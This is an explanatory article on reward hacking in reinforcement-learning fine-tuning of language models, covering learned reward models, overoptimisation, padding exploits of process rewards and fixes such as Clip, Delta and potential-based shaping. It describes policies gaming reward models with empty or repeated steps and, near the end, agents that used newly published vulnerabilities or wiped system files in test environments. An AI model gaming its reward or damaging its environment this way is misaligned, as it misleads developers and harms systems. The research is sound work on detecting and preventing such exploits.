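# Exploitation of learned reward models when language models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning

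## What a learned reward is and how a policy comes to exploit it

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to finish training a language model. The model writes answers, a procedure gives each answer a numerical score, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. When the task is a sum with a known result, a few lines of code can compute the reward. No such code exists for judging whether a summary is good, so developers train a second model to score it. They also do this to score each step of a proof, not only its result. The second model is called a reward model, and its scores are a learned reward.

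A reward model only approximates what its developers want, so training can raise the scores it gives while the answers do not improve or even get worse. Researchers call this reward exploitation, or reward hacking. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the typical results as repetitive, wordy or stylistically overblown answers that the reward model scores highly and people rate poorly.

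### Policies and updates

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of a whole output, given the prompt, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, the model is a *policy*. Sampling an output means drawing one according to these probabilities, so an output with probability 0.05 turns up about once in twenty draws.

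In each update, the algorithm samples several answers to a prompt and obtains a reward for each. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward the policy currently earns on that prompt. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two widely used algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), differ in how they estimate the average. PPO trains an extra network to predict it, while GRPO averages the rewards of several answers to the same prompt.

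Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out what such updates do to a single answer, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact averages. Each answer has a logit, a raw number that the policy turns into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the total. In the simplest case, where answers share no features, the logit of answer *y* grows at the rate

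π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's current average reward. So a score counts only relative to the average, and an answer whose score never changes can gain early in training and lose later, once the average has overtaken it. Rare answers also move slowly, however high their score, because π(y) multiplies everything.

### The success reward and the four learned rewards

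The *success reward* is not learned. It is 1 if the final answer passes a correctness check, such as a match with the known result, and 0 otherwise. Because the check covers only the final answer, a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the full reward, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out. The reward also comes only once, at the end of the answer, which is one reason developers add learned rewards to it.

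An *outcome reward model* estimates whether a whole solution is correct. Developers sample many solutions, label each one with the correctness check, and train the model to predict the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy,

−[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

where y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the predicted probability of correctness. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive.

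A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. The loss is the same, summed over steps, but the labels are harder to get. They can come from people, as in the PRM800K dataset, which consists of solutions to competition mathematics problems with human labels on the steps. A cheaper method is to have a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and use the share of continuations that reach the right answer as the step's label. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, stress that human labels measure whether a step is correct, whereas continuation labels measure how promising the solution is once it includes that step. Neither quite measures how much the step contributed. A true statement that doesn't advance the solution can get a good label from both sources, because it is correct and leaves the chance of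 success roughly unchanged.

Where nobody can say what the right answer is, people can often still say which of two answers is better. A *preference reward model* learns from such comparisons, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out as follows. Each answer has a hidden score R, and the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is

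σ( R(A) − R(B) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives it 0.95. Training minimises −log σ( R(winner) − R(loser) ) over the collected comparisons, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's until the leads fit the observed choices. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

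The fourth kind is a *language-model judge*, which reads the answer and writes a verdict or grade from which a program extracts the number. Some judges use a rubric, a list of criteria written by a person or a model. An off-the-shelf model can judge without extra training, but developers also fine-tune models to do it. Any blind spots in the judging model carry over to its rewards.

### The training objective

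Developers can use these rewards singly or together. For mathematical reasoning, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, wrote the combination as one quantity for training to maximise. Lightly rewritten, it is the average, over questions q and over solutions s that the policy samples, of

α · Σₖ r(q, s₁…sₖ) + C(q, s) − β · log( π(s|q) / π₀(s|q) )

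The first part is the learned reward, summed over all the steps of the solution. The term r(q, s₁…sₖ) is the reward model's score for the solution up to its k-th step, and the weight α sets how much the learned reward counts. If the reward model scores whole answers, the sum has a single term. The second part, C(q, s), is the success reward, which is absent on tasks without a correctness check. The *return* from a given step is the total reward from that step to the end of the output.

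The third part penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference, normally the policy from which training started. π(s|q) is the probability of the solution under the policy in training, and π₀(s|q) is its probability under the reference. If training has made a solution ten times as probable, the natural logarithm of the ratio π/π₀ is 2.3 and the solution loses 2.3β of reward, where the weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of this logarithm over the answers that the policy now writes is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). It is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the penalty is used because it keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model was trained.

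With the penalty, the best attainable policy is what *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls an exponential tilting of the reference policy. Each answer's new probability is proportional to π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ), where r is now the whole reward. A small β makes the exponential steep, so the top-scoring answers get nearly all the probability.

### Exploitation as distinct from error

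The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, and the *gold reward* is the better measure of quality that the proxy stands in for. Human judgement is the natural gold reward, but it is expensive to collect in bulk. Much of the experimental work therefore follows a design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which replaces the human with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the gold score at any time. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and took the gap that later opened between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the policy had exploited the proxy. The gap grows as optimisation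 goes on. Past some point the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall, and training beyond that point is called *overoptimisation*.

Exploitation, then, is a rise in proxy reward that optimisation produces and the gold reward does not match. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a different definition, calling a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot's true reward is one point for each of three rooms cleaned, but its proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on the proxy, 1 to 0, but lower on the true reward, 1 to 2. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one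 of them is constant. Practically every learned reward is hackable in this sense, so developers cannot use the definition to choose between two of them.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. In the paper's language-model experiment, where a larger reward model again supplied the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37, compared with 9.16 after training without a penalty and 16.81 after training with a well-chosen KL penalty. This definition is easier to apply, but it excludes a policy that improves on the base policy and then loses half that improvement while its proxy reward keeps rising. A developer would want to know about that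 policy too, so the broader definition based on the gap is more useful here.

Exploitation is different from ordinary inaccuracy. Every reward model makes mistakes, and many are harmless. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Selecting outputs with high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise, so their gold reward is lower on average than their proxy score. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward still rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It cannot explain a gold reward that falls. They attribute most of the fall to *extremal Goodhart*, where optimisation leads the policy to produce outputs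 unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

A reward model can thus be right about nearly everything the starting policy writes and wrong about the answers that training makes more likely. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the danger lies in answers that the reward model greatly overrates, because optimisation concentrates on them. More data of the same kind does not solve this. Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons between the starting policy's answers yield only the best fit for those answers, which is generally not the best fit for a later policy's answers unless the reward model can represent human judgement exactly.

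### An example with three kinds of answer

For example, a policy might give three kinds of answer to a prompt. Careful answers make up 30 per cent of its output and have a true quality of 1. Rough answers make up 65 per cent and have a true quality of 0. The remaining 5 per cent are padded answers, which are confident, long and empty, and also have a true quality of 0. The reward model correctly gives careful answers 1 and rough answers 0, but it gives padded answers 3.

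This reward model is good by the usual test. When one of two answers sampled from the starting policy really is better, the model scores it higher 93 per cent of the time.

We now train the policy on the proxy alone, with no success reward and no KL penalty, using Shang and colleagues' logit rule with a step size of 2. The average proxy reward starts at 0.30 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.45. In the first update, the logit for careful answers rises by 2 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.33, the logit for padded answers rises by 2 × 0.05 × (3 − 0.45) = 0.26, and the logit for rough answers falls by 0.59. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the probabilities in the second row of the table. Repeating the update gives the remaining rows.

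| Updates | Careful | Rough | Padded | Average proxy | Average gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 49% | 43% | 8% | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 66% | 23% | 11% | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 68% | 15% | 17% | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 55% | 11% | 34% | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 23% | 6% | 71% | 2.35 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 6% | 2% | 91% | 2.80 | 0.06 |

The policy's answers get better for the first three updates, mostly because careful answers replace rough ones. Then the average proxy reward passes 1, which is the score of a careful answer. Careful answers now have a negative advantage, so each further update makes them rarer, even though the reward model still gives them the same score. The proxy average rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that average would see nothing wrong. The gap between the proxy and gold averages was 0.15 before training, which is ordinary error,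 and 2.74 after six updates. On fresh pairs from the final policy, the reward model picks the better answer less than 3 per cent of the time. The correlation between proxy and gold, which Laidlaw and colleagues use in their definition, has fallen from 0.49 to −0.72.

The overrated answer's initial probability makes a large difference. If padded answers begin at 0.05 per cent instead of 5 per cent, with rough answers making up the difference, six updates roughly halve their share and the gold average reaches about 0.95. This agrees with a theorem by Shang and colleagues, who proved that over a fixed stretch of training, wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable outputs hardly alter the result. Padded answers still take over in this calculation, but thousands of updates later. Rarity offers less protection in real models because their answers share parameters. An update that favours one long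 answer can also raise the probability of similar answers, including some that the policy has never sampled.

A KL penalty changes where training ends. The KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.55 after three updates and 2.47 after six, so the penalty would be much larger for the later policies. With β = 2, the tilting formula gives a final policy with 36 per cent careful answers and 16 per cent padded ones, and a gold average of 0.36. With β = 0.5, padded answers make up 88 per cent and the gold average drops to 0.10. No value of β raises the final gold average above 0.37, whereas the unpenalised run had a gold average of 0.68 at its third update. The penalty limits how far the policy follows the proxy but does not correct the wrong score of 3.

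A correctness check changes the score itself. Suppose this prompt has a check that adds 1 to the reward, and only careful answers pass it. If the learned reward has weight α, a careful answer earns α + 1 in total and a padded one earns 3α, so careful answers earn the most when α is below one half. This threshold holds only if the padded answer's learned reward cannot exceed 3. When the learned reward is a sum over steps, a policy can raise it by writing more steps, so no fixed α above zero is certain to be small enough.

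## Adding a learned reward to a correctness check

Mathematics questions usually come with known answers, so a developer training a model on them already has a correctness check. A learned reward could add information about the steps that lead to an answer, but it requires training a second model and gives the policy something to exploit. Gao and colleagues wrote the combined training objective and measured whether adding the learned reward helps.

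### The success reward with and without a learned reward

They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose Alibaba model with 1.5 billion parameters, for five epochs (passes through the training questions). The questions came from MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems. The main test used MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems. *Greedy accuracy* is the share of these problems that the policy solves when it always picks its most probable next token, and *sampling accuracy* is the share it solves when it draws tokens according to their probabilities.

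Both reward models also started from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. To get labelled solutions, the researchers had a larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, write 16 solutions to each question, and they kept the questions with both correct and wrong solutions. The outcome reward model learned from these labels. For the process reward model, the larger model continued each solution eight times from every step, and a step counted as correct if at least one of the eight continuations reached the right answer. These step labels take a lot of computing. A question whose 16 solutions have eight steps each needs 1,024 continuations.

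During training, a correct final answer earned 5 points, the learned score had a weight of 1, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.1. Scaling the success reward to 1 gives the learned reward a weight of α = 0.2.

Before training, greedy accuracy was 24.90 per cent. Training with the success reward alone raised it to 30.58, and adding the outcome reward model left it almost unchanged at 30.57. With the process reward model added, it fell to 11.16 after one epoch, less than half its starting value. Gao and colleagues report that early figure because the policy deteriorated further in later epochs. Sampling accuracy fell much less, from 16.79 to 14.68. Greedy decoding may have suffered more because a model that always picks its most probable token gets stuck in loops more easily.

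### Why the outcome reward model made no difference

The outcome reward model estimates whether a solution is correct, which the check already determines during training. A perfect estimate would only raise the reward for a correct solution from 5 points to 6, and a wrong one would still earn 0.

Real estimates contain errors, but with these weights the errors can do little harm. The outcome score lies between 0 and 1, so a correct solution earns between 5 and 6 points and a wrong one between 0 and 1. Errors in the score can change the order among correct solutions or among wrong ones, but they cannot put a wrong solution ahead of a correct one.

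That reordering might have helped on hard questions. When all eight solutions that the policy samples for a question are wrong, the success reward is the same for each, but the outcome scores still differ and so give the update a direction. The scores are higher for wrong solutions that look more like correct ones, which may or may not be closer to being correct. In this experiment, adding the outcome scores had no net effect. Answer length and the number of steps also changed much as they did with the success reward alone. Gao and colleagues hypothesise that the outcome model is redundant, and the arithmetic of the weights supports this.

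Outcome reward models are still useful after training. When a user asks a new question, there is no known answer to compare with, and a model that estimates correctness can pick the best of several attempts. Good performance at this task is little evidence that adding the model's score to a correctness check helps during training.

### Why the process reward model did harm

The return includes the sum of the step scores. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so no step can lower the return. Even a step with a score near 0, meaning it is almost certainly wrong according to the reward model, adds a little.

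The policy quickly learned to exploit this. The length of its answers and the number of steps rose steeply, while the steps became shorter, until some were a single word or emoji. Gao and colleagues print one such output, a response to a question asking for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its opening steps are "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". These steps name parts of a solution without carrying them out, and they score between 0.93 and 0.98. Much later, a step containing only an emoji scores 0.20, and the steps "ready" and "nothing" score 0.12 and 0.13. The output's total return was 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1 and a correct answer adds only 5, it must have had at least 142 steps.

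A correct answer is worth 5 points, but six padding steps that score 0.9 each are worth 5.4, so a wrong solution with six such steps beats an otherwise equal solution that is correct and has none. If each padding step scores 0.13, it takes 39 steps to do the same. Reducing the weight of the step scores from 1 to 0.1 would raise the number of steps scoring 0.9 needed from six to 56, but a policy that writes more than 140 steps could still easily exceed that.

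The labelling rule is probably part of the reason empty steps score above 0.9. A step is labelled correct if any of eight continuations from it succeeds. Suppose the larger model solves a given problem in one attempt out of four. A harmless but useless step leaves that rate unchanged, so the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90 per cent. The reward model is therefore trained on labels that are usually positive for steps that achieve nothing. The rule is also insensitive to harmful steps, since a step that halves the chance of success from 50 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of a positive label only from 99.6 to 90 per cent.

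A policy that solved the problem and then padded its solution would receive both rewards. But the updates depend on differences in return between solutions, and here most of the difference can come from length. If a correct solution has 10 steps, a wrong one has 110, and every step scores 0.9, the wrong one's return is 85 points higher. The update therefore makes the wrong solution more likely, along with any bad reasoning it contains.

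The KL penalty was also too weak to prevent this. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty cancels a step score of 0.9 only if training has made that step about 8,100 times as probable as it was under the starting policy. Language models also tend to continue a repetition once it has begun, so even the starting policy would give a high probability to the fiftieth copy of a line. The penalty on that copy is therefore close to zero.

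Gao and colleagues also tried standard normalisation, which usually means subtracting the mean step score and dividing by the standard deviation. Greedy accuracy fell from 29.66 after two epochs to 12.36 after five. Normalisation gives the worst steps a negative reward, but any step that scores above the average still raises the return, and the policy still learned to exploit this, though a little later.

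This can also happen when the reward is not learned. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes training Llama3.1-8B with a reward formula that depended on an answer's length as well as its correctness, and that penalised long wrong answers less than short wrong ones. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The pressure to do so was strongest when accuracy was low. The researchers added a penalty for repeated sequences of words, which improved results on the test tasks and shortened the reasoning. Such a penalty catches literal copying, but it could miss much of the padding in the process-reward run, where one filler word follows another.

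### Length penalties and length normalisation

Gao and colleagues tested which rewards favour repetition, without training a policy on each, by artificially lengthening solutions and comparing their returns with those of the originals. In one example, a word problem about sharing baseball cards, they appended nonsense steps such as "Step done" and "Step end", repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence, "The answer is: 110". The lengthening adds no reasoning, so a reward that gives the longer solution a higher return encourages padding.

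The plain sum of step scores gave far higher returns to solutions with nonsense steps and to those with a repeated middle step. So did a length penalty, a remedy that earlier work had used against long answers in training from human preferences. Gao and colleagues describe it as a constant deduction for each step, but in their formula the deduction grows with the step's position:

r′ₖ = rₖ − k · c

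Here rₖ is the process reward model's score for the k-th step, r′ₖ is the reward after the change, and c is a constant that the developer chooses.

If the deduction really is constant, any padding step that scores above it still raises the reward, however long the solution gets. If the deduction grows by c with each step, padding raises the reward only up to a point, but that point is hard to set well. With c = 0.05 and steps that score 0.9, a six-step solution gets 4.35 from its step scores after deductions, and the same solution padded to 17 steps gets 7.65. Raising c to 0.13 means a seventh step lowers the reward, but a correct solution that needs 15 steps then loses 4.77 points on its last nine, nearly the whole success reward. The penalty depends on a step's position, not its content, so it cannot distinguish a long proof from a padded one.

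Length normalisation divides every step score by the number of steps K:

r′ₖ = rₖ / K

With normalisation, the return from the steps is their average score, which cannot exceed 1, so padding can no longer outweigh the reward of 5 for a correct answer. Normalisation passed the test with nonsense steps, because their low scores pull the average down. Both normalisation and the length penalty failed when the researchers repeated the last sentence often enough.

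Averaging the step scores explains this failure. If five steps score 0.8 and a final statement scores 0.98, the average is 0.83. Adding 20 more copies of the final statement raises it to 0.95. Whenever a step scores above the average, repeating it raises the return. The gain is small, but any policy can find it, and the repetition doesn't make the answer less correct.

### Clip and Delta

Using a solution's lowest step score instead of the sum would also limit the return. Gao and colleagues kept the sum but changed its terms in two ways, which a developer can use separately or together.

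*Clip* subtracts a threshold η from every step score and replaces any positive result with zero:

r′ₖ = min( rₖ − η, 0 )

The paper gives no value for η. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0, a step that scores 0.5 earns −0.4, and the step "ready", which scores 0.12, earns −0.78. No step can earn more than 0, so the 142 or more steps of the earlier example would together earn at most 0. In the tests on lengthened solutions, the return under Clip fell as the repeated pattern grew longer.

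Clip creates a weaker, opposite incentive to use fewer steps, because each step is another chance to lose points. Ten steps that each fall 0.05 short of the threshold lose 0.5 points in total, the same expected loss as when the chance of earning the 5-point success reward falls by ten percentage points. A policy could avoid this loss by leaving out or merging steps. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists solutions with too few or overly short steps among the common forms of reward hacking, along with meaningless repetition.

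*Delta* replaces each step's score with the difference between that score and the next one. For a solution with K steps,

r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1

r′ₖ = rₖ for k = K − 1

r′ₖ = 0 for k = K

The last step gets no process reward because the success reward already applies to it. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9. Their Delta rewards are 0.1, −0.15, 0.95 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. The rewards from the second step onward add up to 0.8, that step's score.

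This holds for any solution. The rewards from step k to the end are

(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + (r_K₋₂ − r_K₋₁) + r_K₋₁

Every score after rₖ occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses, or telescopes, to rₖ. With the weight α and the success reward C, the return from any step before the last is therefore

α · rₖ + C

and the return from the last step is C. Whatever the policy adds later, the scores of the additional steps cancel. Since rₖ is at most 1, the return also has an upper limit.

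PPO adjusts the probability of each step according to the return from that step onward. Under the plain sum, a step followed by a hundred more is also credited with all their scores. Under Delta, it receives only its own score and the success reward, however many steps follow. A smaller incentive to write easy steps remains, because a copied step that scores 0.97 still receives 0.12 more than a difficult step that scores 0.85, although both may leave the policy equally able to finish the problem. Delta bounds the return, which is a weaker guarantee than leaving the best policy unchanged.

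Applying Clip before Delta removes much of that remainder. With a threshold of 0.8, the copied step and the difficult step both receive 0, and only steps that score below the threshold lose reward. The process reward model then flags probable errors, and its fine distinctions between good steps no longer affect the reward.

When Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was trained with the success reward alone, its greedy accuracy was 30.58. Clip alone gave 30.30, Delta alone gave 30.68, and the two together gave 31.44. Sampling accuracy was 27.05 with the success reward alone and between 27.96 and 28.40 with the three variants. All three variants stayed stable for the full five epochs, so the changes stopped the collapse.

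Another way to protect the check is to make the process reward depend on it. Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method included in the survey by Liu and colleagues, counts the process reward only if the program passes an execution test. A wrong program then gets no reward for its reasoning, however long. But if the process reward were still a sum over steps, a correct program with padded reasoning would outscore a correct program without padding.

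### How much the repaired process reward adds

Preventing the collapse may not make the process reward an improvement on the success reward alone. Gao and colleagues trained six models from the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families with the success reward alone and with the process reward added, using Clip and Delta. The table gives greedy accuracy on MATH in per cent, then the change in greedy and sampling accuracy from adding the process reward.

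| Model | Before training | Success reward | With Clip and Delta | Greedy difference | Sampling difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 24.90 | 30.58 | 31.44 | +0.86 | +1.15 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 69.98 | 70.26 | 70.94 | +0.68 | +1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 76.00 | 76.34 | 76.78 | +0.44 | +0.41 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 57.54 | 60.14 | 60.54 | +0.40 | +1.78 |
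| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 75.30 | 76.42 | 76.00 | −0.42 | +0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.30 | 83.16 | 83.38 | +0.22 | +1.27 |

The gains under greedy decoding are all below one point, and one is negative. The largest, 0.86 points, is 43 problems out of 5,000. If the two versions of that model made their mistakes independently, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points. They probably share many mistakes, which would make it somewhat smaller. This standard error reflects only the choice of test problems. Accuracy also varies between training runs that differ only in random seed, and Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars that would show by how much.

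Other settings in the same experiments affected accuracy more than the process reward did. With the success reward alone on the smallest general model, sampling eight solutions per question instead of one raised greedy accuracy from 29.12 to 30.58. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, increasing the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 questions raised it from 59.06 to 60.14, more than twice the gain from the process reward.

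The sampling figures are better evidence for the repaired reward. All six differences are positive, averaging 1.2 points, and a fair coin would land heads six times in a row only once in 64 tries. Still, a policy can raise its sampling accuracy by concentrating on answers it already preferred, without learning to solve anything new. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, a rough measure of what a model can do at all, changed by between −0.18 and +0.44 points. Qwen2-7B-Instruct did slightly worse on this measure with the process reward, at 83.22 against 83.40, although the paper states that the process reward improved every measure on every model apart from greedy accuracy on Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct.

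The paper's main table compares the trained models with the untrained ones, which overstates the effect of the process reward. The sampling accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose by 28.46 points, but training with the success reward alone raised it by 27.19. The untrained model often produced strange characters when sampled.

A developer with a reliable check therefore loses little by starting with the success reward alone, and should tune that run properly before crediting a learned reward with any improvement. Step scores are most likely to help on a task so hard that the policy almost never succeeds and the success reward is nearly always zero. These experiments did not include such a task, since even the weakest of the six models solved 56 per cent of the MATH problems at least once in 16 attempts before training. The experiments also included no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

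### Which rewards DeepSeek uses

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the same choice at a much larger scale. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters, using GRPO and two rewards that a program can compute. The accuracy reward depended on whether a math answer matched the known one or code passed its test cases. The format reward, which had equal weight, depended on whether the model put its reasoning between designated tags.

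*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, whether for outcomes or for steps, because the company had observed policies exploiting such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken substantial computing power and complicated the process. An earlier version of the report, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), also objected to process reward models because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. That version claimed that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". The later wording, that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking, is easier to defend, since Clip and Delta kept training stable on small models.

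With the success reward, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. This shows that a correctness check can be enough for a strong base model, but a well-built process reward might still have helped. The scale of the run makes DeepSeek's caution about learned rewards easier to understand. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, so little would have stopped the policy from exploiting a learned score.

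DeepSeek's graph of reward exploitation involves a different kind of learned reward, a preference reward model. The company needed one after R1-Zero to train DeepSeek-R1, which was also meant to be helpful in ordinary conversation. The developers collected 66,000 pairs of answers, had an earlier model judge each pair four times with the answers in random order, discarded pairs without a clear difference, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths. When they trained a policy against the reward model, the reward model's scores kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declined.

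DeepSeek responded by using the learned preference reward only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning. Reasoning problems kept their rule-based rewards throughout. Over this stage, the model's score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness graded by a GPT-4 model, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029. *DeepSeek-R1* still lists reward hacking as an unsolved limitation for tasks such as writing, which have no reliable check.

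DeepSeek's later models keep the correctness check but change the rewards used alongside it. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), simple rule-based verifiers and test cases supply the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek has dropped reward models that output only a number. Instead, the policy itself judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek also sets a different length penalty for each of the model's reasoning modes, so the developers still control length with a separate term.

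The successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, came out in September 2026. Its model card, reproduced in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, describes post-training "without algorithmic modifications" and attributes the changes to new data, especially automatically generated tasks for agents. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* cites the technical report's finding that agents in training occasionally used newly published software vulnerabilities or wiped important system files in their test environments. DeepSeek classes this as reward hacking. The article does not make clear which rewards the agents were raising, but an agent that can alter its test environment may be able to pass the test without doing the task.

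## Adding step rewards without changing which answer is best

Delta limits how much reward a policy can gain by padding, but it does not guarantee that the correct answer still gets the most reward. Researchers worked out in the 1990s which added rewards do guarantee this, while studying *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal.

### The bicycle and the theorem

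Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account of an early failure. They rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. It earned a reward on part of each circle and received no penalty on the rest.

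Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions. Each move subtracts 1 point, and reaching the goal adds 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every forward move, a forward move gains 2 points and a backward move still loses 1. Moving forward and back then gains 1 point per round trip, without limit, so heading for the goal is no longer the best policy. Subtracting 3 points for every backward move fixes this, because the round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

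Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. A *potential* Φ gives a number to every state, which for a language model is the prompt plus everything written so far. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the added reward is simply the rise in potential. The theorem is that such a reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, provided that the potential is zero once the output has ended. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further knowledge of the task, no other form of added reward has this guarantee.

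For text with γ = 1, the proof takes a few lines. Let s₀ be the prompt and s₁ to s_K the states after each of the K steps. The added rewards sum to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_K) − Φ(s_K₋₁)] = Φ(s_K) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, leaving −Φ(s₀) because Φ(s_K) is zero. All answers to a prompt share the same s₀, so their totals shift by the same amount and their order stays the same. The return from step k onward shifts by −Φ(sₖ₋₁), which depends only on text the policy has already written. This argument doesn't assume that the policy is optimal, so, as Klassen notes, this kind of shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

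A policy that repeats correct but useless steps is like the bicycle riding in circles, because each repetition earns a positive score that is never taken back. But the bicycle returns to an earlier position, whereas a repeated step makes the text longer, and the reward model may score the longer text higher. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the solution cancels any gain from this. If the potential is 0.4 at the prompt, 0.6 after one step and 0.8 after two, and the third step ends the solution, the steps earn 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, for a total of −0.4. If the policy first pads the solution until the potential reaches 0.95, the padding earns 0.15, but the last step then earns −0.95, so the total is still −0.4.

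That end condition is easy to violate. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a model's scores for reasoning as the potential in GRPO training and sets the prompt's score to zero. The step rewards, which are differences in potential, therefore add up to the finished response's score. The paper presents an invariance theorem, but if this kind of score is simply added to the success reward, it acts as an ordinary learned reward for whole answers. A wrong answer can then get the highest total reward if the score varies more than the success reward does.

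*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that rewarding a milestone only once stops a model from collecting the reward repeatedly but can still change which course of action is best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends using a language model's scores as a potential, because bad scores in any other dense reward can also change which one is best. The cancellation requires the same number to appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a developer using a judge whose scores vary between readings should score each state once and reuse the result.

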